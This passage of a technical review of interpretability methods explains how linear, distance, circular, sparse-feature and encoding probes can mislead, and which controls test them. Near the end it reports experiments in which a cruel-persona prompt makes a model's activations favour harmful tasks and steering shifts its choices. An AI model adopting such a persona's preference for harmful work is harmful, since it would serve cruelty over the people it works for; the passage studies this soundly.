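Suppose the mean activations for the ten values have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Every pair is then equally far apart, so the means do not form a circle. Yet some B sends self-direction's mean to 0 degrees on a circle, stimulation's to 36 degrees, and so on through the list, so that all 45 distances match the target exactly. Another B arranges the values alphabetically around the circle, also with no error. Such a B exists even without the right angles, as long as no mean is a weighted sum of the others, and ten means in 2,048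 dimensions are very unlikely to include one that is.

Testing B on new texts does not solve the problem. Suppose that ten linear probes work well on new texts, each giving a score s near 1 for its own value and near 0 for the others. If t₁ to t₁₀ are the values' places on the circle, one can combine the probes into

position of x = s₁(x)t₁ + s₂(x)t₂ + … + s₁₀(x)t₁₀

A new text about power scores 1 on the power probe and 0 on the rest, so it is placed at power's position. The map from activations to positions is also linear, apart from a constant that cancels when one position is subtracted from another. Therefore, if linear probes can tell the ten values apart, a distance probe can show them in a circle on unseen texts, in any order the researcher chooses.

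Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, generalised the distance probe to any shape. The researcher specifies the distances, the method converts them into coordinates, and ridge regression predicts those coordinates from activations. They note that the regression has the same form as a linear probe.

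As a control, they shuffled the labels of their examples. For calendar dates in Llama-3.2-3B, this lowered the circle's score on held-out examples from about 1.93 to 1.00, where higher is better. For times of day, the circle scored only slightly above the control, at 1.21 compared with 0.99.

This control shows that the method does not find shapes in pure noise, but it would not expose a value circle that the method itself created. Shuffling the labels text by text mixes up the values, but the method can also fit real, recognisable values to the circle in any order. Testing for that requires a control that keeps each value's texts together and moves whole values to other places on the circle.

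Training ten separate probes and then comparing their directions avoids the problem, because the training doesn't use the circle and the 45 pairwise cosines might not match it. A distance probe has the advantage that it can find a circle in a small subspace when larger components, such as topic, dominate the cosines. But evidence for such a circle has to come from values that weren't used to fit B.

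### Testing on unseen values

The test leaves out one value at a time. To leave out benevolence, the researcher removes every text labelled with it, fits B to the other nine values, and applies B to the benevolence texts. If the activations contain Schwartz's circle, these texts should land between tradition and universalism. The researcher repeats this for each value and measures how far its texts land from their predicted position.

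When the ten means are all at right angles to each other, the other nine contain no information about where benevolence belongs. Ridge regression with a constant term then puts benevolence at the average of the other nine positions, which is about a ninth of the way from the centre of the circle towards the side opposite benevolence. The manufactured circle passes the test on unseen texts but fails this test of placing a left-out value. Chance performance can be worse than random guessing, so it is better to estimate it by repeating the procedure with the values in other orders.

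A value may land next to its neighbour only because their texts share vocabulary. A harder test leaves out a whole group, such as benevolence and universalism, so that B is fitted without examples from that part of the circle. Failing this test is weaker evidence against the circle, because B is fitted on only eight values.

The same problem occurs in research on images. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) fitted linear maps from an image network's representations to people's judgements of how similar pictures were. This raised the variance explained from 30% to 60%. But a map trained on fruits did not work on animals, and maps applied to a category they were not trained on did worse than the original representations. Maps trained on five categories, however, improved predictions for a sixth. *Transforming Neural Network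 Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (2020) also tests separately on held-out comparisons and held-out images.

These projects had far more data than the value circle provides. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) used 4.7 million responses about 1,854 objects. Even so, its preliminary experiments showed a trade-off between matching human judgements and keeping the representation useful for other tasks.

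### Predicting a position on a circle

A circular probe predicts an angle θ using two linear outputs, one trained to predict cos θ and the other sin θ. The researcher then converts the two outputs back into an angle. Predicting degrees directly would work badly, because 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers but close together on the circle.

With self-direction at 0 degrees, stimulation at 36 and hedonism at 72, a text with outputs of 0.2 for the cosine and 0.5 for the sine has an angle of about 68 degrees, closest to hedonism. Its distance from the centre, 0.54, roughly indicates how clearly the text belongs anywhere on the circle.

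A circular probe suits quantities that repeat, such as dates or times of day, especially if the researcher can test it on positions on the circle that were held out of training. With ten values, it has the same risk as a distance probe. The training labels already place the values on a circle, so the probe may reproduce that circle even if the activations don't have that shape.

Good predictions do not show the shape of a representation either. Chatbot conversations repeat a cycle, so the tokens in each round can be numbered from 0 to 0.5 during the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 during the assistant's. In a small Llama model, a linear probe for this number and a circular probe for its sine and cosine improved on guessing the average by about the same amount. Neither probe did better than guessing the average when the activations were shuffled. The model could represent the position along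 a line, around a circle, or on a helix that combines the two.

The shapes are hard to separate partly because most of the tokens came from the assistant's turns, which cover half of the cycle. Over that half, the cosine rises steadily from −1 to 1 and has a correlation of 0.99 with position. A representation that only tracked progress through the assistant's reply would therefore also predict much of the circular target.

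Tiblias and colleagues had a similar difficulty with dates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 2.27, a semicircle 2.15 and a straight line 1.85. They needed 500 resamplings of the data to identify a clearly best shape for most tasks. When the task was only to tell whether a date fell in a warm or a cold month, six of their seven shapes had identical scores, because two groups have no order to test. Bayesian model comparison can also be used to choose among fitted shapes, and it penalises the more flexible ones.

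### A curve that a linear probe reads well

A linear probe can be very accurate even when the model does not represent a quantity along a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. This requires the model to track how many characters are already on the line. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985.

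The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance, and within them the averages followed a twisting curve. The two results are compatible because a linear probe can read a value exactly even when the points lie on a curve. On a helix with points (t, cos t, sin t), for example, it can read t from the first coordinate.

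The curve is convincing partly because nobody trained a probe to produce it. Researchers can do the same for values by averaging the activations for each value and finding the main directions of variation before comparing them with the circle. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count, which changed where Claude broke the line.

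Gurnee and colleagues also found that the cosine between the average activations for two counts falls below zero as the counts move apart, then rises above zero again. They call this "ringing" and show that it arises when a curve that would ideally take up many dimensions has to fit into a few. Two values could therefore have a negative cosine because the model packs many values into a small subspace, even if it doesn't treat the two as opposites.

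### Probes on sparse features

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the representation of character counts in sparse features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time:

f = max(0, Ex + c)
x ≈ Df + d

Each row of E is a ready-made linear probe for one feature, with a cut-off at zero, and the matching column of D is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues used a related method, a crosscoder with 10 million features. Ten of those features tracked the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters.

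To build a value probe, the researcher trains a linear classifier on the feature activities f instead of on x, preferably with a penalty that leaves only a few features. Inspecting those features helps show what the probe relies on. If the main features in a benevolence probe respond to hospitals and nurses, the probe may be detecting the topic rather than benevolence. The dictionary is also trained without value labels, so it cannot have been fitted to the circle, although a researcher could still select features that happen to form one.

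Tiblias and colleagues list several drawbacks of sparse autoencoders. Training one can take billions of tokens, each works only for its own model, and simpler methods have outperformed them at steering. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a general feature for caring may stay inactive on texts about nursing. The columns of D are better for comparing geometry than the rows of E, because the columns correspond to patterns and the rows to probe weights. If several features represent one value, the researcher needs a fixed rule for combining them.

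### Encoding probes

All the probes so far predict a property from activations, whereas an encoding probe predicts the activations from several properties at once. For value texts, these might be the value labels, emotional tone, topic and length. The researcher fits a ridge regression with all the properties, removes one, fits it again and measures how much less of the variation in activations it explains. If removing the benevolence label makes no difference, that label adds nothing to what the other properties explain.

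An encoding probe can separate properties that tend to occur together. Suppose that emotion shifts activations by (2, 0), benevolence by (0, 1) and power by (0, −1). If 80% of the texts about each value are emotional, and 20% of the neutral texts are, the differences in means are (1.2, 1) for benevolence and (1.2, −1) for power, with a cosine of 0.18. An encoding probe that includes emotion, fitted with little or no regularization, recovers (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. The data must include some unemotional value texts and some emotional neutral texts. If emotion and value always occur together, no regression can separate them.

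Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models of speech and text in *Beyond Decodability*. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe nevertheless left more of the activations unexplained than removing the speaker did, so the higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that the model mainly represents them.

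The encoding probe and an ordinary probe also gave different results after fine-tuning. In a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variation that the encoding probe could explain in the top layers, and speech sounds added almost nothing. An ordinary probe could still identify the sounds in those layers at above the baseline rate. In the text model BERT, grammatical properties and word identity each explained some variation that the other did not, and word identity explained more.

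These comparisons depend on how much detail the researcher uses to describe each property. When Shen and colleagues cut their description of word identity from 100 numbers to 25, the contribution of word identity in the speech model fell to about 57% of the original, and with 10 numbers it fell to about 29%. A single yes-or-no label for benevolence could likewise look unimportant beside a detailed description of topic. An encoding probe also measures only associations, so it cannot show that the model uses a property.

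### Matching the probe to the question

| Question | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| Can a simple probe detect the value in new texts? | Linear probe |
| Does the value depend on combinations of coordinates? | MLP, compared with a linear probe on unfamiliar data |
| Do only a few tokens carry the value? | Attention pooling, compared with mean pooling |
| Which recognisable features does the probe rely on? | Linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features |
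| Do the ten value directions form a circle? | Ten separate linear probes or differences in means, followed by their cosines |
| Does some subspace contain the circle? | Distance probe, tested on unseen values |
| Where in a repeating cycle does an input fall? | Circular probe, compared with a line and other shapes |
| Does the value explain activations beyond emotion, topic and length? | Encoding probe |

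## Controls for what the probe could have learned without the model

A probe that recognises benevolent texts with 90% accuracy may not have found anything the model computed. Perhaps 90% of the texts were benevolent, or the probe memorised which topics went with which label, or it relied on words such as "helped" and "neighbour" that any classifier could count. Controls test such explanations by repeating the experiment with one part changed.

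| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trains the probe on real activations with the labels in random order | Label frequencies are enough to reach the score | The probe reads vocabulary, topic or style |
| Random vectors | Replaces every activation with random numbers | Label frequencies are enough to reach the score | The probe reads vocabulary, topic or style |
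| Random directions | Scores the texts along an untrained direction | Almost any direction would separate the texts | The trained direction follows vocabulary, topic or style |
| Control task | Gives each word or topic a fixed, arbitrary label | The probe memorised a label for each word or topic | The probe learned a general rule about the text that has little to do with the model |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on the words alone | Vocabulary is enough | Any good text model would do as well |
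| Embedding layer | Probes the word vectors before the first layer | The layers add nothing to the word vectors | The layers add something that accompanies the value, such as topic |
| Randomised model | Probes the same architecture with random weights | The architecture and the input are enough | Training taught the model about language in general, and the probe relies on that |

### Shuffled labels and random inputs

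Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, used shuffled labels and random directions to check probes for political parties. They collected parties' answers to political statements, and the comments explaining those answers, from voting-advice websites in six countries. They put each answer into a prompt that asked a language model which party had given it. They then trained a linear probe for each party on the model's average activation to tell that party's answers from the rest.

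The party probes had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on held-out data, compared with about 0.33 for probes trained on shuffled labels and 0.24 for random directions. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. F1 combines precision (the share of texts the probe assigns to a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of texts in the class that the probe assigns to it).

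These controls rule out label frequencies and directions that fit the labels by chance as explanations for a high score. But parties have favourite phrases and policies, so a classifier that only counted words might also score highly. Shuffling the labels breaks every connection between the text and the party, including word choice, so it cannot show which connection the probe used.

A shuffled-label control can also miss near-copies that fall on both sides of a train-test split. If the data contain ten versions of one comment and the researcher shuffles labels one example at a time, the versions get different labels, so recognising the comment no longer helps the probe. The control then scores near chance even though the near-copies inflated the real result. Giving all versions of a comment the same random label would expose this inflation. This check would suit the party data, since Ball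 and colleagues wrote ten prompt templates for each country.

Random vectors are most useful when some labels are much more common than others. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify the relation between two nouns. One relation was hypernymy, in which one noun names a category that includes the other, as "bird" includes "robin". On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's F1 score for hypernymy was 0.49. The researchers then replaced each word's activation with a random vector and trained a new probe, which could learn only how common each relation was. Subtracting the new probe's score from the original left 0.25.

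For indirect pairs such as "robin" and "animal", the probe on another model, LLaDA, scored 0.37. Random vectors did slightly better, so the probe's score was no evidence of the indirect relation.

Cao and colleagues also kept all forms of a word on one side of the train-test split. In earlier work they cite on the language model BERT, a hypernymy probe was over 90% accurate when the training data included one word of each test pair, but under 60% when it included neither. Random vectors would not have revealed this problem if each occurrence of a word had a different vector, because the probe could not have recognised the word from one occurrence to the next.

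### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Grammar does not predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

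They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on activations from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is the most accurate by a tenth of a percentage point, but its accuracy is the least informative about ELMo. A probe that can memorise arbitrary labels for 92.8% of words could also memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, and so do well without any grammatical information in the activations. The linear probe is nearly as accurate on the real task and much worse at memorising arbitrary labels. The large MLP's accuracy cannot rule out that it memorised the real labels, though this does not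 prove that it did.

Cutting the MLP to ten hidden units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the arbitrary labels, so linear probes need a control too.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which could explain its small lead in accuracy.

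Value labels usually apply to whole texts, so a control task for values should assign labels to something that recurs across texts, such as a topic. For example, a researcher could label every text about school uniforms "benevolent" and every text about fishing quotas "neutral", then test the probe on new texts about the same topics. If the probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts the real ones, its score for benevolence may come from recognising topics.

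### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method that has no separate probe. This method trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to place before the sentence, then takes the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction.

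| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The two controls give conflicting rankings of the methods. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for logistic regression. But it also learns the least from the random model, where it barely beats always guessing the most common part of speech (12.6%).

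All three methods did worse on the control task when GPT-2 had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity. A probe can memorise a label for "dog" only if it can recognise "dog", and the trained activations make words easier to recognise.

Selectivity remains useful for comparing two probes on the same activations, as in the ELMo example. A difference in selectivity between layers or models is harder to interpret, because it may reflect how easily a probe can identify words in each. The prompting result is also hard to interpret, because the prefix changes the model's computation and random weights may make a good prefix hard to learn.

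### Information and description length

A more basic objection is that researchers should not restrain probes at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). If the aim is to measure how much information activations X contain about labels Y, the relevant quantity is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the average uncertainty about a label in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. A probe's expected loss in bits on new data cannot be lower than H(Y|X). Subtracting that loss from H(Y) therefore gives a minimum for the information present. A better probe gives a higher and more accurate minimum, so the best probe is the one that predicts new labels best, even if it is a large MLP.

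The same mathematics limits what the answer can reveal. A model computes its activations from the text, so

I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; text)

A model's activations cannot contain more information about benevolence than the input text does. If they preserve the whole text, they contain exactly as much, and so do the activations of a random network that maps different texts to different activations. The amount of information therefore cannot distinguish a model that represents benevolence from one that merely stores the words, but the two can differ in how easily a probe can extract that information.

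Description length measures this ease. Voita and Titov proposed it for probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). One imagines sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, using as few bits as possible. If the probe gave the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs

−log₂ p

bits. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and 0.1 costs 3.3 bits.

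The receiver starts without a trained probe, so the cost has to include learning one. In the online version of the method, one divides the n examples into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to n. With K possible labels, the first block costs t₁ log₂ K bits because there is nothing to learn from yet. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels already sent and use it to encode the next block. The total is

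L = t₁ log₂ K + sum over later examples j of −log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where p comes from the probe trained on all the blocks before the one that contains j. Dividing n log₂ K, the cost without any probe, by L gives the compression.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts, each labelled benevolent or neutral, and compares two layers:

| Texts sent | Cost per label, layer 2 | Cost per label, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
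| 1–100 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 101–200 | 0.9 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 201–400 | 0.7 bits | 0.4 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Total | 450 bits | 360 bits |

By the last block the probes predict equally well, so their final losses would show no difference between the layers. But the compression is 2.2 for layer 2 and 2.8 for layer 12, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn benevolence from layer 12. The method also makes a fixed limit on probe size less necessary, because a large probe that has to memorise each case predicts the early blocks badly, which adds bits to its code length.

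Description length still depends on the type of probe and the order of the examples. Labels that can be predicted from a few common words also compress well, so description length, like accuracy, needs to be compared with results from word counts and randomised models.

### Word counts, embeddings and randomised models

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used a word-based control when studying how models assign blame. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader, who knows about the workers, chooses that building. The researchers trained probes on activations recorded just before the model gave its verdict, to read whether each person acted intentionally, acted freely, knew what would happen, could have prevented it and had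 a duty to do so. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, approached 90% for intention and duty in the larger models.

Probes with shuffled labels stayed near 50%. For the lexical control, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on short sequences of characters from each scenario, giving less weight to sequences common to many scenarios. The activation probes beat this classifier at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but the paper reports no consistent advantage for the two smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

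They also held out whole types of scenario, which made it harder for either kind of classifier to rely on familiar settings. But the activation probes still had an unfair advantage. The models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, so the activations could contain information from sentences such as "the general did not know about the workers", while the lexical classifier saw only the original scenario. The test would be fairer if the lexical classifier were also given the model's written reasoning.

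Probing the embedding layer shows how much of the probe's performance comes from the model's word vectors before any layer has combined them. The comparison needs mean pooling, because the last token's embedding contains only the last word. If a benevolence probe does as well on averaged embeddings as at layer 12, there is no evidence that the layers in between made benevolence easier to read.

A randomised model also removes what the layers learned in training. Probes can still do surprisingly well on one. If every word has its own random vector, the average over a text still depends on which words the text contains. With hundreds of dimensions, a probe can in effect classify texts by counting words, using weights that give "generous" and "cared" high scores and "profit" a low one.

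*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in a brain scanner. Standard methods found apparent responses to emotion because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many brain regions at once. To guard against similar mistakes in probing, the paper compares a trained model with B randomised ones:

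p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

The first test used probes on BERT to classify 1,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Most of the probe's lead over guessing was therefore available without training BERT. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the trained model's advantage over the copies grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the randomised models.

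In the third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on the place names. This time the 100 comparison models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer.

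The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings. By the end of the network, they led the random layers by about 25 standard deviations. This is very strong evidence that training the layers helped, but the improvement in prediction was small. The number of standard deviations can be large just because the randomised models all score alike, so a researcher should also report the difference in accuracy or explained variation.

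Both kinds of randomised model are useful controls for value probes. A fully random model shows what the probe can learn from the words as arbitrary symbols. A model with trained embeddings and random layers also keeps what the embeddings learned in training about individual words, such as the similarity of "kind" and "generous". If the probe does better on the fully trained model than on either control, the trained layers have added information beyond the embeddings.

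*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a control, but this is little use for an ordinary linear probe. A probe trained on the rotated activations can learn weights rotated to match, and the angles between value directions stay the same. Testing a whole arrangement of directions requires a different kind of null test.

### Position and length

A probe may also rely on an activation's position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced this problem when they used probes on step-by-step answers to predict whether an activation copied into another run would produce the right answer. Activations from early in an answer succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by estimating the position and predicting the usual success rate there.

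The experiment had two control tasks. The origin control gave every activation at a given position in an answer the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the position. The within-position control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This kept the success rate at every position but broke any other link between an activation and its label.

| AUROC, averaged over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
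|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Origin control | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Within-position control | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The origin control shows that the probes could detect position to some extent. But the within-position control scored only slightly above chance (0.5), so the success rate at each position was of little use for prediction. All 50 real probes scored higher than the within-position control, though the smallest margin was only 0.04. This control can't show whether the probes detected easy questions, because shuffling labels across questions also removes differences in difficulty.

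Text length can inflate a value probe's score in the same way. Suppose half the texts are long and half are short, and 80% of the long texts but only 20% of the short ones are benevolent. A probe that detects only length is right 80% of the time. A control with ordinary shuffled labels would score about 50%, so a real score of 85% would look impressive even though it is only 5 points better than length alone.

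The researcher can instead shuffle labels separately among the long texts and the short texts, in both the training and test data. A control probe can then reach 80% by detecting length, which shrinks the real probe's lead from 35 points to 5. If lengths varied more, the researcher would use narrower groups. Matching lengths when collecting the data is better, because it also keeps length out of the probe's direction.

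### Applying each value probe to every value's texts

If there are probes for several values, another control is to test each probe on the texts for all the other values. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BACH-V* with ten values, which are not Schwartz's ten: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 relevant sentences and 400 irrelevant ones, then explained its understanding of each. It rated every token of these explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. The researchers trained sparse linear probes to predict the ratings from the output of a layer's MLP, and selected the best layer for each value.

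They then made a table with a row for each probe and a column for each value's texts. A courage probe that responded to anything that sounded admirable would score high across its whole row, while one specific to courage should score highest in the courage column. In all six models tested, probes scored significantly higher on their own value's texts than on the others.

The researchers made three such tables. The first used held-out explanations written by GPT-4o. The researchers had also used these explanations to choose the layers, so the results may be slightly inflated. The second used descriptions of events, some written by GPT-4o and some taken from public sources such as Wikipedia and CNN. One describes children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but never uses the word "curiosity". The third used written reasoning about decisions. Probes trained only on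 the abstract explanations identified the right value in all three tables.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have distinct representations of the ten values. The tables are good evidence that the probes detect more than a general moral tone, and the event descriptions make it unlikely that the probes respond only to a value's name. But texts about curiosity also share words such as "discovered" and "explore", so a word-counting classifier could score highest in the same cells. The probes' average scores agreed closely with relevance ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those models rated the same texts and could have responded to the same words.

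A researcher could make the same tables for word counts, a randomised model and a separate text encoder, in each case training a classifier on the abstract explanations and testing it on the events. If the word-count classifier learned the terms "curiosity" and "desire to know" from the explanations but failed on the diary story, while the probe on the trained model succeeded, vocabulary alone could not explain the probe's result.

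## Separating what the model prefers from what the text is about

If a model prefers mathematics problems, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict many of its choices, and most controls will not reveal the mistake. The probe will outperform one trained on shuffled labels. It will probably also outperform one trained on a randomised model's activations, because models learn a great deal about mathematics during training. The same problem arises whenever content and preference are correlated. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a probe for harm will also predict what a chatbot avoids.

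Researchers can separate a model's preferences from a text's topic by changing what the model prefers while keeping the task the same. If an instruction makes the model dislike mathematics, a topic detector will still give mathematics problems high scores, but a preference probe should give them low ones. Gilg and colleagues built much of their work around such tests.

### Unseen topics and text encoders

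The 6,000 tasks came from real ChatGPT requests, instruction-following exercises, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set two values against each other. The table gives the correlations between the ridge probes' predicted utilities and the measured ones.

| Model | New tasks | Tasks on topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

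A further experiment on Gemma shows why the second column matters more. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The later probes predicted utilities almost as well as the original on familiar topics, but the correlation on unseen topics collapsed after the first removal. Gemma's activations therefore contain several directions that predict its preferences through topic, and a random test split cannot distinguish them from the one that generalises.

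The text-encoder baseline also tests whether a probe is picking up what the text is about rather than what the model prefers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both outperformed the probe on the encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the margin was larger on unseen topics.

The encoder is much smaller than either chat model and may represent the tasks less well, which would make it easier to beat. But its probe is trained on the chat model's own utilities, so it can pick up anything in the text that sounds good or bad, which would make it harder to beat.

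A probe sometimes does worse than a baseline that doesn't use the activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe on a model's activations to predict how a route the model had not chosen would continue in a small symbolic world. The probe was right on 2% of paired test cases, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%.

### The same task under an evil persona

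For their main test, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. For each request, they gave Gemma a reply that carried it out and recorded the activation at the end of the reply. They did this once with no persona, which they call the Assistant, and once with a prompt describing a man who enjoys cruelty. They subtracted the average score for harmless tasks from the average for harmful ones.

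| Harmful minus harmless | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The tasks and replies were the same under both personas, so a probe that only detected harm should have kept its negative difference. With Gemma's probe, the difference became positive instead. A milder persona, an AI that believes it has experiences, shrank the difference without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the reversal.

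The encoder's difference stayed negative but shrank by about two thirds. The encoder reads the persona prompt along with the task, and the text itself shows that a cruel man is being asked for something cruel. In another test, an instruction to always lie reversed the encoder probe's scores for true and false statements, so a reversal alone does not establish an evaluative representation. The evidence from the evil persona is better because the difference reversed in the activations but not in the encoder, which was given the same conversation.

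That clean contrast appeared only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the difference between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not change sign.

The probe also tracked smaller changes of preference in both models. With prompts such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the change in the probe's score for tasks about the subject correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. On Gemma, the correlation was still 0.86 for tasks such as a mathematics problem about cheese. Gilg and colleagues also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character love or hate an activity. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

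These results rule out a probe that only detects topics. The prompt states who likes what, so the results are weaker evidence against a probe that only extracts this information from the text. Running the text encoder on the same biographies would show how much of the effect it can reproduce from the text alone.

### Transfer between personas

A probe trained on the Assistant may predict another persona's choices just because the two personas like similar tasks, so its predictions should be compared with the correlation between the two personas' utilities. For the Assistant and the evil persona, this baseline was −0.15, yet the Assistant's probe, applied to activations under the evil prompt, predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on one persona and tested them on another for all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas, including a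 mathematician, a power-seeking strategist and a slacker. The probe's correlation was higher than the baseline for every pair.

So the personas share some of their preference representations, but perhaps not much, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variance. When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its predictions still matched the first persona's preferences more closely. Across pairs that excluded the Assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the persona used in training and 0.43 with those of the active persona.

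The weights of the seven probes were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09. Gilg and colleagues reasonably don't treat this as evidence of separate representations, since probes with very different weights can detect the same feature. Converting the weights to patterns would give a better comparison.

Results for personas created by fine-tuning are mixed. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned characters tested. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, a probe trained on the Assistant had a correlation of −0.10 when tested on the sadist, and one trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 when tested on the Assistant. Probes trained and tested on the same version reached 0.94 and 0.71. Probes may transfer between personas only in smaller models or when a prompt creates the persona.

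### Preference or compliance

Steering with the direction can change Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues used it to raise the rate at which Gemma chose the boosted task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Under six persona prompts, the same Assistant-trained direction raised the average rate from about 5% to about 95%. A pilot on Qwen with ten pairs of tasks found almost no effect. Removing the direction from Gemma left at least 98% of its choices unchanged, so being able to steer choices with a direction doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on it.

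The best evidence that the direction does not mean "do as the persona prompt says" comes from steering the evil persona on pairs with one harmful and one harmless task. If the direction increased obedience to the prompt, Gemma would only be following instructions when the evil persona seemed to change its preferences, and boosting either task should have pushed the persona towards harm. The persona instead chose whichever task the researchers boosted, even when that task was harmless.

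They give several other arguments:

- Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message hardly weakened the steering, which ran from 10% to 90% instead of 6% to 94%.
- The Llama characters had no persona prompt to comply with.
- Prompts such as "you love math; you find cheese tedious" do not say which should win for a mathematics problem about cheese, and the probe still tracked the model's choice.
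- The probe's training data contained no persona prompts.

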